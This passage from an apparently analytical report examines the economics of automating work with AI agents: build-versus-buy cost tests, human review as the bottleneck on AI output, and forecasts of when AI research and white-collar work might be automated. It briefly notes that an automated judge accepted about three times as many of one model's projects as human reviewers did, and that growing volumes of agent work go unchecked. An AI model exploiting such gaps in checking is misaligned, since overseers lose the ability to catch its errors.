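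*Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg et al., 2024) was an early attempt to apply such a test to a whole economy. It compared the cost of building and running computer vision systems, which recognize things in images, with the wages they would save. At the prices of the time, the tasks worth automating made up only 23% of the wages that US employers paid for tasks computer vision could do. In the paper's example, a small bakery employs five bakers who earn $48,000 each and spend 6% of their time checking ingredients by eye. Automating the checks would save at most about $14,000 a year, far less than the system would cost.

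Most of the bakery's cost comes from developing a system for one narrow task. An employer can use a general agent without developing anything, so development costs no longer rule out automation for small businesses and rare tasks. But the employer still has to pay for supervision on every task, and that cost doesn't fall when tokens get cheaper.

Malo and colleagues apply a similar test to software. A company should build a tool if the total cost of writing, verifying, moving to, hosting and maintaining it, and of dealing with its failures, is less than the cost of buying one. Suppose 20 employees use a screen recorder that costs $15 a month each. Over three years the company pays $10,800, plus perhaps $700 for setup and administration, for a total of $11,500. Building a replacement might cost $300 in tokens, $1,200 for ten hours of checking and $500 for the move. Hosting at $20 a month and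 two hours of maintenance a month would add $9,360 over the three years, and a 5% chance of a $10,000 failure would add $500, for a total of $11,860. Building would cost slightly more than buying even if the agent were free. Cutting maintenance to one hour a month would save $4,320 and make building much cheaper.

So far the test seems to favor buying for most companies. The share of US software investment that went to software firms write for themselves fell from 14.0% in 2022 to 13.3% in 2025, although the government values such software by developers' pay, so this measure would not capture extra software built by the same staff. In a 2026 survey, 18.6% of developers whose organizations build software in-house said they were replacing paid vendors. In a McKinsey survey, however, 32% of respondents said their organization had decided against at least one software purchase because it could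 build the feature with coding agents. Such decisions could affect vendors' sales before they show up in national statistics.

Malo and colleagues describe the Craft suite, a set of 12 applications meant to replace products such as Photoshop and Excel. The project's team and their agents produced the suite, with 2.6 million lines of code, in 12 days. In the project's own plans, the applications have a median rating of 50% ready for real work.

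### Checking as the limit

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that supervision will eventually determine how much companies can gain from AI. The cost of doing a task with AI keeps falling as computing power grows, but the cost of checking the result falls much more slowly because it depends on people's time and experience. A growing amount of work is therefore cheap for agents to do but too expensive for anyone to check.

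Catalini and colleagues divide work into four groups by how much it costs to automate and how much it costs to check. Agents can safely take over work that is cheap to automate and affordable to check, such as software with good automatic tests. Tax advice may be cheap to produce but expensive to check, since an error can stay hidden for years. They call this second group the "Runaway Risk Zone" because companies can profit by using the results unchecked while others bear part of the loss. People keep the work in the other two groups, which is hard to automate, whether or not anyone can check it. METR's original tasks are all scored automatically, so forecasts based on them mostly concern the first group.

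Suppose a firm has ten reviewers who each spend 30 hours a week checking agents' work. At GDPval's average of 109 minutes per check, they can check 165 results a week. If the firm's agents now produce 165 results a week and their output doubles every 3.6 months, they will produce about 1,660 a week in a year. The reviewers will then be able to check only a tenth of the results, and better agents would mainly add to the work that goes unchecked.

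The firm could check a random sample instead. If 5% of the 165 sampled results are bad, the margin of error is 3.3 percentage points, which is good enough to monitor quality. But about 75 bad results would remain among the 1,495 unchecked ones, which may be acceptable for internal summaries but would be very expensive for tax returns.

Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI instead of people to check AI work can create false confidence, because both systems may miss the same errors. For example, the automated judge for the Remote Labor Index accepted nearly three times as many of GPT-5.5's projects as people did. Automation may also reduce the supply of human checkers. People usually learn to recognize bad work by doing routine jobs for several years, so if firms stop hiring beginners because agents do those jobs, they will have fewer experts later.

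The argument is theoretical, and its weakest assumption is that checking can't get much faster. Some checks, like timing a training script, take a fixed amount of time, but better tests or clearer reports could speed up others. The argument fits the evidence from GDPval and from software companies, where review already takes up much of the time agents save. Catalini and colleagues also use it to explain why chatbots, image generators and short pieces of code caught on first, since users can judge those in seconds.

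### Early or late automation

The case for early automation depends mostly on METR's assessment of Anthropic. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, because faster research produces better models that speed up research further, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Lifland and colleagues now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, which is roughly the point when a company would rather keep its AI researchers than the best human ones. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

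The group's linear extrapolation of models' "research taste", their skill at choosing what to try, gives July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated gives late 2027, and extending staff's estimates of their own speedup gives mid-2028. The group's full model gives February 2027 when restricted to runs that match a 1.7-fold speedup in November, and a later date when the runs must also match a 1.2-fold speedup in May.

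These two speedups also suggest how fast progress could compound. The part of the speedup above 1 grew from 0.2 in May to 0.7 in November, or 3.5-fold in six months. At that rate it would reach 8.6 by November 2027, for a 9.6-fold speedup from AI. But METR said it would not have been surprised if Anthropic's overall speedup were only 1.3 instead of 2. By the same calculation, AI's part would then be about 1.2, the same as in May, and there would be no growth to extrapolate. METR and Anthropic's researchers both say they are very uncertain how to interpret much of the redacted evidence. The evidence is too weak to support a forecast accurate to the month, but strong enough to justify preparing for 2027.

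The case for late automation relies on measurements of ordinary work. OpenAI's agents fail most half-day tasks without help, agents complete fewer than one in six of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects, and workers report that AI saves them little of their total time. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speedup on three measures, but these are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. The speedup may not extend to work that is harder to check. Research at an AI company consists partly of work that a program can check, so early automation of AI research could still be followed by slow automation elsewhere.

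In a November 2026 debate hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040 as a median date for full automation and about a 20% chance that AI would surpass every human expert before 2029. It is hard to get a date as late as 2040 from the time-horizon trend. Even starting from OpenAI's internal 80% horizon of 12 minutes, agents would reach a work-year by about the middle of 2034 if the horizon doubled every seven months. For them to reach it in 2040, the doubling time would have to lengthen to about a year. Anyone who expects full automation in 2040 must therefore think either that the trend will slow sharply or that much of what people do at work isn't a task with a length.
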